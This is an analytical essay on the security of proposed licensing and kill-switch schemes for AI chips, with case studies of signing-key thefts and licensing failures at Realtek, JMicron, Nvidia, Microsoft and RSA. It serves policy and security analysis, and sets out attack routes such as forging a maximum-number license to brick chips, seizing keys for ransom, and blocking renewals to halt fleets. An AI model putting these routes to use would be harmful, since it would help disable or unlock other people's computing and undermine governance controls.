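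The monitoring program is read-only, but the records could still be used to stop chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an authority could make license renewal depend on a chip's reported location or activity. An intruder without a signing key could then alter the records to show a data center's chips in the wrong country, and the authority might refuse to renew their licenses.

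### Theft, deletion and disruption

Petrie (2025) considers three attacks on the licensing system outside the chip: stealing the license keys, deleting them, and cutting the connection between the chips and the authority. Stealing the keys helps an attacker run chips without permission. Deleting them or cutting the connection helps an attacker stop other people's chips, and neither requires a copy of the key. Anyone who can send a valid disable command, destroy the license keys or block renewals can therefore stop a fleet.

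Petrie writes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the license keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. They would run until their allowances were used up and then never start again, because nobody can change the public key built into the circuits of his 2025 design. In the 2024 firmware design, though, the maker could sign an update containing a new public key for the regulator. A chip completes its secure boot before it looks for a license, so one that had halted could presumably still load the update.

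Cutting the connection does less damage, because chips can start again once renewals resume, and couriers could carry requests and licenses in the meantime. Each chip's request would be about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, so the requests from a data center with 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte, which fits easily on a memory stick. But couriers help only if the authority can still sign licenses, which it can't do if an attacker has disabled the signing service itself.

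An attacker could also combine these methods by copying the license key and then destroying the authority's copies. The attacker would then be the only one able to issue licenses, and could demand a ransom for them. Petrie's backups in several places would make this harder, but each backup is another copy to steal.

In the firmware design, a thief could apparently use a stolen license key to stop chips as well as to run them. The thief could sign a license with the highest number the chip can store and an allowance of a single clock cycle. Once the chip had used that license, it would reject every genuine one, because none could have a higher number. The thief would have to get the false license to the chip, perhaps by breaking into the server that distributes genuine ones. Limiting how far the number could jump from one license to the next would make this attack much harder.

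### One million chips without renewals

Imagine a million chips that run continuously on seven-day licenses. Their renewal dates are evenly spread, so about 143,000 chips need a new license each day, and none has a spare. If *N* chips have licenses lasting *L* days and renewals stop for *t* days, the number that have halted by the end is

$$\text{chips stopped} = N \times \frac{t}{L} \qquad (t \le L)$$

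After *L* days, all of them have stopped.

| Length of outage | Stopped with 7-day licenses | Stopped with 30-day licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 142,857 (14%) | 33,333 (3%) |
| 3 days | 428,571 (43%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 7 days | 1,000,000 (100%) | 233,333 (23%) |

The cost grows faster than the number of stopped chips, because the chips that halt first also stay off longest. If every chip restarts as soon as renewals resume, the work lost is

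$$\text{chip-days lost} = \frac{N\,t^2}{2L} \qquad (t \le L)$$

With seven-day licenses, a one-day outage prevents about 71,000 chip-days of computing, and a three-day outage prevents about 643,000. Thirty-day licenses reduce the loss from a three-day outage to 150,000 chip-days.

These figures leave out restarts. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers on, so a chip with six days left that lost power during the outage could not run again until renewals resumed. With seven-day licenses, if a tenth of all chips restarted during a one-day outage, regardless of their renewal dates, about 229,000 chips would be down instead of 143,000. An attacker who could block renewals and also cut the power to a data center could stop all of its chips on the first day. In the firmware design, a chip could start again with any unused license in its memory.

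*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes measuring the allowance in arithmetic operations. The busiest chips would therefore run out soonest, so renewal dates might not be the best guide to which chips stop first.

Longer licenses protect owners against an outage at the signing service, but they slow an emergency halt in the same proportion. If a regulator refused all renewals, half of the chips would still be running after three and a half days with seven-day licenses, or after 15 days with 30-day licenses. A laboratory that had just renewed could continue for the full seven or 30 days. The regulator can refuse one laboratory and still renew licenses for everyone else, whereas an outage affects every owner.

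Renewing early has the same tradeoff. If owners renewed their seven-day licenses three days early, and each chip added the new allowance to what remained, a three-day outage would stop no chips, provided renewals were up to date when it began. A seven-day outage would stop about 571,000 chips instead of a million. But a regulator would need up to ten days to halt every chip.

Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months and letting the authorities lengthen that interval in quiet times and shorten it in a crisis. However, a chip's owner could ignore the change until the existing deadline arrived. Officials would therefore have to anticipate a crisis, because the shorter interval might take three months to reach every chip.

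They also suggest letting chips return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many can work together. If chips under those rules needed no further renewals, destroying the keys would leave owners with small groups of working chips instead of none. But owners could also choose the basic rules themselves, which would limit what a regulator could do in an emergency.

### What the firmware key already puts at risk

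A supporter of licensing might reply that chips already depend on their maker's firmware-signing key, so a license key adds little to a risk customers accept.

That is largely right about secrecy. A simple license key would not help a thief steal data, though signed malicious firmware might. Petrie and colleagues accept that their secure processor adds something to attack, but they expect it to improve security overall. They argue that its enclosure would block some physical attacks and that encrypting traffic between chips would protect models from insiders. But a maker could offer both the enclosure and the encryption without any power to halt the chips.

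The argument is weaker when it comes to keeping licensing enforceable, because licensing brings in a second key holder. In the firmware design, a thief can defeat the license check with either the regulator's key or the maker's. If each had a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$$

This is almost double the risk from the maker's key alone. The percentages are only illustrative, and a regulator might guard its key better or worse than a chip company. Petrie's 2025 design seems to avoid the doubling by checking licenses in hardware, but the maker then couldn't fix the chips with an update if the authority lost its keys.

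A license key would also be used far more often than a firmware signing key. A maker can sign a firmware release once and send the same file to a million chips. Each license names a particular chip, so weekly licenses for a million chips would require about 52 million signatures a year. The maker can keep its key offline between releases, but the licensing authority would need to sign licenses every day.

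The largest change under licensing is that chips halt unless their licenses are renewed. If a chip maker lost its firmware-signing key today, or its servers failed for a month, its chips would keep running on the software they already had. Even a thief with the key would have trouble stopping them all, since careful owners could delay installing new firmware. With licensing, an attacker could stop the chips by blocking renewals, and owners could do nothing to the chips to keep them running. The existing risk from firmware keys is therefore a poor guide to how often licensed chips would stop working.

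### Governments as thieves and as key holders

Petrie's more ambitious goal is to resist a government that has the chips in its possession and is openly trying to unlock them. Such a government might have skilled engineers and unpublished ways of breaking ciphers, but it would still have to defeat thousands of circuits on every chip unless it stole the license key. A government preparing for a conflict might prefer to destroy the key or block renewals, which would stop a rival's data centers without anyone entering them.

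A government with legal power over a key holder may not need to steal the key. In July 2026, a bipartisan bill in Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off powerful AI models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). It does not cover chips or their keys, but a similar law could force a chip maker that held a disable key to use it, and few companies could afford to refuse for long.

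Legal limits might prevent some abuses. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Such a rule would restrain American officials, but it would not stop a thief, and a foreign chip owner might find it hard to enforce.

Petrie and colleagues argue that a determined government could control AI computing with simpler tools, by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and requiring them to monitor their customers. This is a good answer to fears about what a government would do at home, where it can already send inspectors or close a data center, but it is less convincing for chips abroad. An American official who wanted to shut a data center in Malaysia would normally need help from the Malaysian authorities or the data center's operator. An American license authority could stop the chips there by declining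 to renew their licenses. Supporters want this power to deal with smuggling, but it also gives foreign buyers reason to regard the lawful key holder as a potential attacker.

They would guard against this by requiring several parties to approve any decision to issue or withhold an update. A government would then have to persuade or coerce more than one key holder.

Coercion would also be easier to hide in an escrow system. A government could make an escrow agent hand over keys for years without any user noticing. If it forced a license authority to halt a data center, the owner would notice within days, though that wouldn't get the chips running again. Forcing the authority to issue licenses would be much harder to detect, because the chips would keep working and other countries that relied on the system might see nothing wrong.

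## How guarded signing keys have been stolen

Between 2010 and 2023, attackers stole signing keys from two Taiwanese hardware makers, from Nvidia and from Microsoft. Each key let a thief pass off something false as coming from a trusted source, as a stolen chip-licensing key would, though none of these keys licensed chips. The thieves went unnoticed for between a few days and perhaps two years, and revoking the keys worked much better in some cases than in others.

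### Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its creators wanted to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran, by reprogramming the small computers that control machinery. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical analysis by the antivirus company Symantec, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

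The worm installed two drivers, programs that run deep inside Windows and normally operate a piece of hardware. One loaded early whenever the computer started and inserted the worm into other programs. The other hid the worm's files on memory sticks. Both carried valid signatures made with the private key of Realtek, a large maker of computer components. Windows accepted them because VeriSign, a certification authority it recognized, had certified Realtek's public key. Nothing in the signatures showed that someone other than Realtek had made them.

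The signatures made the worm look less suspicious, but it could spread without them. The earliest version that Symantec found, from June 2009, had unsigned drivers and still reached four target organizations that summer. A version from March 2010, after the attackers had begun signing their drivers, accounted for 69% of the roughly 12,000 infections that the company traced. But that version also had a new exploit for a flaw in Windows shortcuts, so it is hard to say how much the signatures contributed.

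On July 17, 2010, the antivirus company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, this one signed in the name of JMicron, which makes controller chips. At first it was unclear whether the attackers had stolen JMicron's certificate or tricked a certification authority into issuing a new one. Goretsky (2010) reports in *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* that ESET then found the same certificate on JMicron's genuine drivers. The attackers must therefore have used JMicron's own private key. They might have copied it or taken over a computer that was allowed to sign with it.

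Little is publicly known about how either company stored its key, and nobody has explained the thefts. Symantec suggested that someone might have physically entered both companies' premises, but labeled the whole scenario speculation. ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries* (2010) noted that both companies had offices in Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* said this could indicate an insider, but that a malicious program could also have stolen the certificates. The shared location is weak evidence, since the park is a center of Taiwan's chip industry and two hardware makers could easily both be there by chance.

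The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's key on January 25, 2010, and a security company first reported the worm on June 17, 143 days later. They may have had the key for much longer. Symantec thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by the time anyone discovered the worm. VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16. It revoked JMicron's on July 22, five days after ESET's discovery.

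Kaspersky had argued that revoking the certificate of a company as large as Realtek wasn't feasible, because it would make an enormous amount of software unusable. VeriSign revoked it anyway. Windows went on accepting files that were already signed, so Realtek's existing drivers kept working and Stuxnet's drivers kept loading without any warning. As Kaspersky explained, revocation only prevented the attackers from signing more malware.

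Revoking Realtek's certificate made little difference because it had already expired, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet-Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*. The security company F-Secure noted that JMicron's was valid until July 2012, so revoking it prevented two more years of possible use.

Kaspersky dates the JMicron driver to July 14, two days before VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, so the attackers already had the second key by then. ESET found the driver the day after the revocation. The attackers don't seem to have used the second key much. After July 20, Kaspersky's monitoring network detected the driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine.

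A license authority whose key was stolen would face a similar choice about old signatures. Chips could reject every license signed with the old key, which would also stop honest owners' chips until new licenses arrived. Or they could keep accepting existing licenses, including any the thief had already forged.

Later attacks suggest that the thefts from Realtek and JMicron were not luck. According to Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0*, two related spying programs used certificates from C-Media and Foxconn, bringing the total to four Taiwanese companies in three attacks. The article also says that the United States and Israel probably created Stuxnet together, and that many researchers attribute the two later programs to Israel alone. If so, a capable government could steal a hardware maker's signing key roughly whenever it needed one.

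### Nvidia, 2022

In 2022 an extortion gang called Lapsus$ said it had stolen a terabyte of data from Nvidia. It began publishing the files after failing to agree on a ransom, according to TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware*. The first 20 gigabytes included two code-signing certificates and the private keys needed to use them.

HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains that Nvidia had used the stolen certificates to sign drivers and other programs. A thief could use them to disguise malware as an Nvidia driver but not to bypass chip licensing, because they were not the keys for the firmware inside Nvidia's chips.

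The gang could not have published working private keys if Nvidia had kept them only in hardware security modules. The two certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, so usable copies of their keys had survived for about eight and four years past expiry. Nvidia would have lost very little by destroying the keys when the certificates expired.

The gang that stole Nvidia's signing certificates announced the theft, and other criminals were using the certificates within days. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that the certificates had expired but could still help malware load on Windows.

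This was possible because a signature often has to outlast its certificate. If a company signs a driver in 2013 with a certificate that expires in 2014, customers still expect the driver to work in 2015. The usual solution is a timestamp from a trusted service, which confirms that the signature existed on a given date. Computers can then accept signatures made before the certificate expired and reject later ones.

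Windows required timestamps only for certificates issued after July 29, 2015, because Microsoft wanted old devices to keep working. Without a timestamp, Windows couldn't distinguish a signature made in 2013 from one made in 2022. Both of Nvidia's certificates qualified for the exemption, one by two days, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*. All the malware found at the time used the certificate that had expired in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

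From a 2016 version of Windows 10 onward, Microsoft required companies to submit new low-level drivers for its own signature. But Cisco Talos' *Old certificate, new signature* explains that Microsoft made exceptions for computers upgraded from older versions, computers with secure boot switched off, and drivers signed with certificates issued before July 29, 2015. The last exception let attackers pass off a new driver as an old one by forging its timestamp.

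Revocation offered little help. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* notes that some parts of Windows, including the part that checks drivers as they load, don't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked. Administrators could themselves block the certificates, but Tom's Hardware calls this an advanced procedure and warns that a general block by Microsoft might disable genuine older Nvidia drivers. Antivirus programs could still recognize the malware despite its signature, which probably limited the damage.

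Chip licensing could have the same weakness. No license check in Petrie's firmware design involves a date, so an old license-signing key would remain dangerous as long as any chip trusted it, even if the authority had stopped using it years before.

### Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of senior US officials using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts that advised the Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558 and says they operate from China. The board describes them as affiliated with the Chinese government.

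When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system issues a token, a short message that names the account and carries Microsoft's signature. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox without requiring the password again, so anyone with the private signing key can forge a valid token for any account. Token signing resembles chip licensing more closely than driver signing does, because a central service signs many short permissions and other machines act on them automatically.

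The 2016 key was only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft used separate keys for companies and government agencies, so the stolen key should not have worked on State Department accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did.

In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both kinds of accounts in one place, to help developers whose programs served both. A program then needed to make two checks on each token:

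1. Did one of the published keys sign it?
2. Is that key allowed to sign for this kind of account?

Microsoft gave developers software that checked a token's signature but left them to check whether the signing key was valid for that type of account. When the company switched its own mail systems to the combined list of consumer and business keys in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that the software made both checks. The mail systems would therefore accept a token for an ambassador's official mailbox signed with the consumer key.

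The stolen key and this flaw together let the intruders open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key could also have opened other Microsoft and third-party applications, although Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used it only for email.

#### How Microsoft kept the key

Microsoft says the key belonged in an isolated network. Employees needed background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware login devices to work on that network, and they couldn't use email or browse the web from it. The company was much less careful about replacing keys.

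Microsoft had automated key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, for organizations' accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, whose identity system was more than 20 years old. Meanwhile, its staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage that Microsoft linked to the manual process. The company had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but difficulties in strengthening the consumer system delayed this. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

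Microsoft left the old key in service partly because replacing keys had disrupted its customers' work. A license authority would also have a strong reason to postpone key changes if a mistake during one could stop thousands of chips.

#### How the State Department noticed

The earliest known mailbox break-in was in mid-May 2023, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intruders may have started earlier. On June 15, State Department security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day, an alarm they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," produced several alerts.

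The alarm used a log of mailbox access, which the department could see only because it paid for Microsoft's premium service. Few if any other victims did. The activity could have been normal, and the same alarm had been wrong before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. British investigators, following its early advice, spent two days collecting victims' phones and computers. On June 26, about six weeks after the first known break-in, Microsoft found that someone was forging tokens with its own key.

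The intruders had entered accounts at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and of Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key could open almost any mailbox, but Microsoft believes the intruders limited how many they entered to avoid detection.

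#### What revocation achieved

Withdrawing the key stopped the forged tokens almost immediately. The intruders tried and failed to make new ones, then turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Because Microsoft no longer signed anything with the withdrawn key, investigators could tell that any new token carrying its signature was forged.

The exact order of events is unclear, because the Cyber Safety Review Board dates the withdrawal to June 24, two days before it says Microsoft recognized the forged tokens. By July 3, Microsoft had also replaced other signing keys and fixed the flaw in its mail service.

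Revocation worked much better here than against Stuxnet because Microsoft controlled the servers that checked the tokens and could change what they accepted without asking customers to do anything. AI chips are in other people's data centers, so a license authority would depend on owners to install the change, and a smuggler would refuse. Revocation couldn't recover the 60,000 emails. In that respect the theft did the same kind of harm as stealing a decryption key, even though the key only signed messages.

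Telling the victims was difficult too. Some thought Microsoft's warnings were spam and ignored them, so the FBI decided to contact every account owner it had identified. Representative Don Bacon, whose personal account the intruders had entered, was suspicious of Microsoft's request to change his password and changed it without using the link. Chip owners might similarly distrust a chip maker's urgent request to install a replacement for a stolen key.

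### The theft Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft had developed 46 theories about how the intruders got the key. They included an insider who copied it when it was created and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the cipher. In September 2023 the company published what it considered the most probable explanation:

1. In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump.
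2. A software error left the signing key in the crash dump, which should have excluded it.
3. Employees moved the crash dump from the isolated network to one connected to the internet, so that they could study the fault. Automatic scans failed to find the key.
4. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the crash dump, and copied the key.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the last step, because it had not kept them long enough. In a correction on March 12, 2024, it said it had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It also said the software error would have affected whether a crash dump could leave the isolated network, not whether the key was in it. Its original account had called moving crash dumps out consistent with standard practice, but Microsoft now said only that this had been allowed at the time. It still thought the most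 likely explanation was that mistakes had let the key out of the isolated network and the intruders had reached it through the engineer's account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, however, found no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly, and concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the intruders had obtained it. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but did not correct it until four months later, after repeated questions. In the meantime, customers were making decisions on the assumption that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

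The evidence for the 2021 break-in itself is better. Microsoft had bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and given one of Affirmed's engineers access to Microsoft's corporate network. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The intruders copied a login token from the device, used it to pose as the engineer between April and August 2021, and looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft thinks this break-in was probably connected to the later one, mainly because it knows of no other by the same group, but it has no direct evidence of a link.

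If the intruders did take the key in 2021, they had it for about two years before anyone noticed. During that time the key also became more powerful, because in 2022 Microsoft's mail systems began to accept it for organizations' accounts. A change in the software that checks licenses could likewise make an already stolen license key more powerful.

The board considered an unexplained theft far more serious than an explained one, because the victim can't tell whether it has closed the route the thief used. It also remained unclear whether the intruders had taken other keys. A license authority in this position could issue a new key but would have little reason to believe the thief couldn't steal it too.

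#### The review board's findings on rotation and storage

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. If Microsoft had continued to rotate keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up alerts for aging keys, the 2016 key would no longer have been valid in 2023. The Board recommended that cloud companies rotate keys automatically and often, for example every month.

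Monthly rotation would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless long before 2023. It would protect less against intruders who stayed in the network, because they might be able to steal each new key.

The board found that Microsoft had not stored the consumer key securely enough. It recommended isolated systems, such as hardware security modules, that release keys as little as possible, though it accepted that traditional modules might not be practical for very large services. It wanted companies to record all access to private keys and keep those records for at least two years after a key expired. Microsoft had not kept enough records to establish what had happened to a key it was still accepting.

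Other cloud companies already had some of these protections. Google, for example, told the board that it recorded many tokens in a database when it issued them. Such a system would reject a forged token, even one with a valid signature, because the database would have no record of it. The board said that at least one major company used each of the measures it recommended, which is good evidence that they are feasible. The evidence that competitors were safer than Microsoft is weaker, because the companies described their own protections in briefings.

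Google, which rebuilt its system after attackers broke into it in 2009, has since linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that attack and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. If the link is right, the same people had been trying to obtain this kind of key for more than a decade, and Microsoft's defenses had to fail only once for them to succeed.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says that by September 2024 the company had moved its signing keys for both consumer and organizational accounts into hardware security modules, with automatic rotation. It then moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory stays encrypted while they run, and began moving the service for organizations. According to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, about 95% of the machines that sign for organizations had moved by November 2025.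 The work was still unfinished more than two years after the intrusion, even at one of the world's richest technology companies.

### AI systems as attackers' tools

The thefts from Realtek, JMicron, Nvidia and Microsoft all happened before AI systems became as good at finding security flaws as they are now. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) warned that attackers using AI could find weaknesses and combine them into a route through a network faster than people could by hand. Microsoft had built an AI system to do the same for its own defense, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the problems the system reported. The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft also combined weaknesses, relying on both an old key that was still valid and a missing check in the mail software. Past thefts may therefore understate the risk to keys on connected computers, although defenders can use the same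 tools to find the weaknesses first. Past thefts are probably a better guide to the risk for keys in offline vaults, where a thief would still have to break in or recruit an insider. However, Microsoft sells security products, and its general warning doesn't measure the added risk to signing keys.

### Estimating the chance of a theft

Known thefts alone don't show how likely a license authority is to lose its key in a given year, because nobody has a count of all the similar keys that thieves could have taken. The security consultancy PKI Solutions cites researchers who found 189 malware samples signed with compromised certificates. But a thief can sign many programs with one key, so this isn't a count of thefts, and it doesn't show how many certificates remained safe.

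If people know of *k* thefts among *N* similar keys over *T* years, and a fraction *d* of all thefts becomes public, the annual risk for each key is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{k}{N \times T \times d}$$

Suppose there were five known thefts in ten years. That count would be consistent with very different levels of risk. If there were 1,000 similar keys and every theft became public, each key's risk of theft would be 0.05% a year. If there were only 100 similar keys and half of the thefts stayed secret, it would be 1% a year, or 20 times as high.

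A large share of key thefts may never become public. Microsoft learned of its loss because one customer had paid for extra logs and written its own alarm. Without that alarm, the intruders might have kept reading mail for much longer. Nvidia's case is a poor guide to detection because the thieves wanted publicity, whereas a government that stole a license key would probably want to keep the theft secret.

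It is also hard to decide which keys are similar to one that signs licenses for most of the world's AI chips. Such a key would attract stronger attackers than a component maker's driver key, but its owner would presumably spend more on guarding it. Microsoft's consumer key is probably the closest match, since an online service would regularly use either key. That leaves one well-documented theft, far too few for a reliable estimate.

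Root keys seem to have a better record. None of the keys stolen in these cases was a root key, and many root keys have been in use for years without any publicly known theft. But a clean record has to be very long to rule out even a modest risk. Imagine 50 comparable root keys, each in service for 20 years, for a total of 1,000 years without a known loss. If each key had a 0.3% chance of theft every year, the probability of such a record would be

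$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

The record would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the annual risk was below 0.3%. A risk just under that level would still give a single key about a 6% chance of theft over 20 years. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every theft, but a thief with a root key would have good reason to use it rarely to avoid detection.

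## How key databases and licensing systems have failed

An attacker can do a lot of damage without stealing a system's root key. Besides protecting that key, an escrow agent has to keep records and answer requests, and a license authority has to run servers that control which chips may work. Four comparable systems failed between 2007 and 2024. Intruders copied secrets from a security company, and spies used a licensing service to disguise malware as Microsoft software. A mistake at Microsoft made its servers reject honest customers, and hackers got into telephone companies' wiretap systems. There is no public evidence that anyone stole a root key in any of these cases.

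### RSA's seed records, 2011

The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new number every minute or so. An employee logging in from home types the current number along with a user name and PIN, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Each token contains a secret number called a seed. Course slides from Boston University give the calculation as

$$\text{code} = H(\text{seed},\ \text{time},\ \text{serial number})$$

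Here *H* is a function that mixes its inputs so that nobody can feasibly work out the seed from a code. The employer's login server has its own copy of the seed and does the same calculation. The security company Sophos explained that publishing the method would probably do little harm, but someone who learned a seed could duplicate the token's codes.

An employer could guard its copies of the seeds, but RSA apparently had copies too, for tokens at many customers. A break-in at RSA could therefore weaken the logins of companies whose own defenses had held. About 40 million people used the hardware tokens, according to Dark Reading's *Lockheed Martin suffers massive cyberattack*.

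The attackers sent RSA staff a phishing email titled "Recruitment Plan 2011." It landed in the junk folder, according to the Boston University slides. RSA disclosed the theft on March 17, 2011. Redmond Magazine's *RSA Tokens Used in Hack* (2011) reports the company's assurance that the thieves still needed information only its customers had.

That was true, but the missing information wasn't hard to get. A thief with a list of seeds wouldn't know which one belonged to which employee. But a program that recorded an employee's keystrokes could capture the user name, the PIN and a few codes, and the thief could test those codes against the list. If the list had 40 million seeds and the codes had six digits, about 40 wrong seeds would produce the first code by chance. The chance that any of them also produced the second code would be about 1 in 25,000. Two codes would therefore almost always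 identify the right seed, and the thief could then calculate every later code.

Researchers thought that attackers had used this method against Lockheed Martin, the largest US arms maker, in May 2011. According to Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack* (2011), RSA confirmed in early June, more than 11 weeks after disclosing the break-in, that the attackers had used data stolen from it. RSA had still not said what was stolen. Sources close to RSA told the news site Ars Technica that the data included seeds, according to Darknet (2011). WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* attributes the theft to Chinese spies.

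RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had held back details to avoid showing the hackers how to attack again. The attack on Lockheed suggests that the hackers already knew how. The secrecy also left customers guessing whether to replace their tokens.

Lockheed disabled remote access for all employees on the day it detected the attack, and told remote workers to come into an office for at least a week. It told all 133,000 employees to change their passwords. It also replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA offered to replace millions more. International Business Times' *Lockheed hack attack used stolen SecurID data* describes the offer as open to any customer who asked, while Route Fifty describes it as limited to high-risk customers. Even at 15 minutes each, replacing 40 million tokens would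 take 10 million person-hours.

RSA's records are the closest known parallel to an escrow database. In both cases, an outside organization keeps copies of secrets built into other people's devices, and the owners have to replace the hardware if the copies leak. Clipper would have made theft harder by splitting each secret between two agencies. But the harm from stolen SecurID seeds was easier to contain, because a new token made the old seed useless. A new Clipper telephone would not have protected calls an eavesdropper had already recorded.

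Most of the RSA case doesn't apply to a chip licensing scheme that uses signatures, because the authority doesn't need a copy of any secret in the chips. It does apply to the backup circuits that Petrie proposed in 2025, which share secrets with the authority. Someone who stole those secrets could unlock the circuits that relied on them, and the owner couldn't fix this by replacing a $50 token, because the secrets would be part of a processor that costs thousands of dollars. RSA's customers were also protected by PINs, which a thief couldn't get from the company's records. Neither Petrie's circuits nor Clipper has an equivalent, and a thief with a Clipper unit key and a recording would need nothing from the telephone's owner.

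### Flame and the Terminal Server licenses, 2012

In May 2012 researchers announced that they had found Flame, a spying program that could spread by posing as a Windows security update. Its signature traced back to a genuine Microsoft root key. The attackers had obtained the signature through a service Microsoft ran to track licenses.

The licenses were for Terminal Server, a product that let employees use a Windows computer remotely. *MSRC 2718704 and the Terminal Services Licensing Protocol*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, explains how they worked. Each corporate customer ran its own license server, which received a certificate from Microsoft. The server then issued licenses, which were also certificates, to the customer's users. Microsoft did not have to approve each user but could still limit how many licenses each customer issued.

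Microsoft gave license servers certificates intended only for checking those servers, but the certificates could also be used to sign software in Microsoft's name, as Microsoft (2012) acknowledged. On versions of Windows older than Vista, every company that had activated a license server could have done this without forging anything, though these companies probably didn't know it.

Vista and later versions rejected these certificates as software signatures because they contained a licensing field that the general certificate check didn't recognize. Flame's creators got around this by exploiting MD5, the outdated method the licensing service used to calculate digests. A digest is a short number calculated from a certificate's contents, and the signature covers only the digest. Researchers had already shown how to make two different certificates with the same MD5 digest. The attackers got Microsoft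 to sign a harmless license certificate, then moved the signature to a matching certificate without the licensing field. According to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), the forged certificate worked on every version of Windows.

This took rare skill. Marc Stevens, who had helped develop the published version of the technique, analyzed Flame at CWI, a Dutch research institute. He found that its creators had used a previously unknown version, and called the work world-class. But they needed the technique only because of one field in the certificate. If the licensing system had not had excess authority, a forged license certificate would have given them little more than free licenses.

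#### How a licensing system came to vouch for software

Microsoft needed to control the root key so that customers couldn't make their own licenses. It chose one that Windows already accepted for Microsoft's products. Unmitigated Risk suggests that Microsoft probably did this to save work, since programmers could reuse an existing check and the staff who ran the other certificate authorities could run this one too. The blog calls this choice Microsoft's largest mistake because it connected a system for counting licenses to the key used to authenticate Windows itself.

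Three further choices made it worse. The certificates permitted code signing, and they did not restrict the names a customer could put on a new certificate. Customers' license servers stored their private keys in ordinary software, where an intruder could copy them fairly easily. None of these choices would have stopped the system from issuing licenses correctly, so Microsoft's staff could run it for years without any sign of trouble.

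Microsoft's licensing service had been running since at least 1999, according to a later post on Unmitigated Risk. Microsoft required outside certificate authorities to stop using MD5 by January 15, 2009, after Stevens and others demonstrated how dangerous it was. But its own licensing service was apparently still using MD5 in February 2010, when Flame's creators obtained their certificate. Nobody seems to have applied the rule to the service, which people thought of as bookkeeping. The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email had a similar cause, in that a key meant for consumer accounts also gave access to government mailboxes.

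#### Repairing the licensing system

*Microsoft releases Security Advisory 2718704* (Reavey, 2012), Reavey's first public statement about Flame, announced that an automatic update would block software signed with the unauthorized certificates. Microsoft revoked the whole licensing hierarchy, past and present, because this was the fastest way to protect the most customers. It then built a new hierarchy under a separate root that Windows computers don't trust, with certificates valid only for licensing.

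Existing licenses kept working, and according to Microsoft (2012), customers had to reactivate their license servers only to add licenses or change the setup. Microsoft could leave those licenses in place because it needed to withdraw only the power to sign software, which ordinary licenses had never used. If thieves stole a chip license key, the authority could not do the same, because the licenses themselves would be in doubt.

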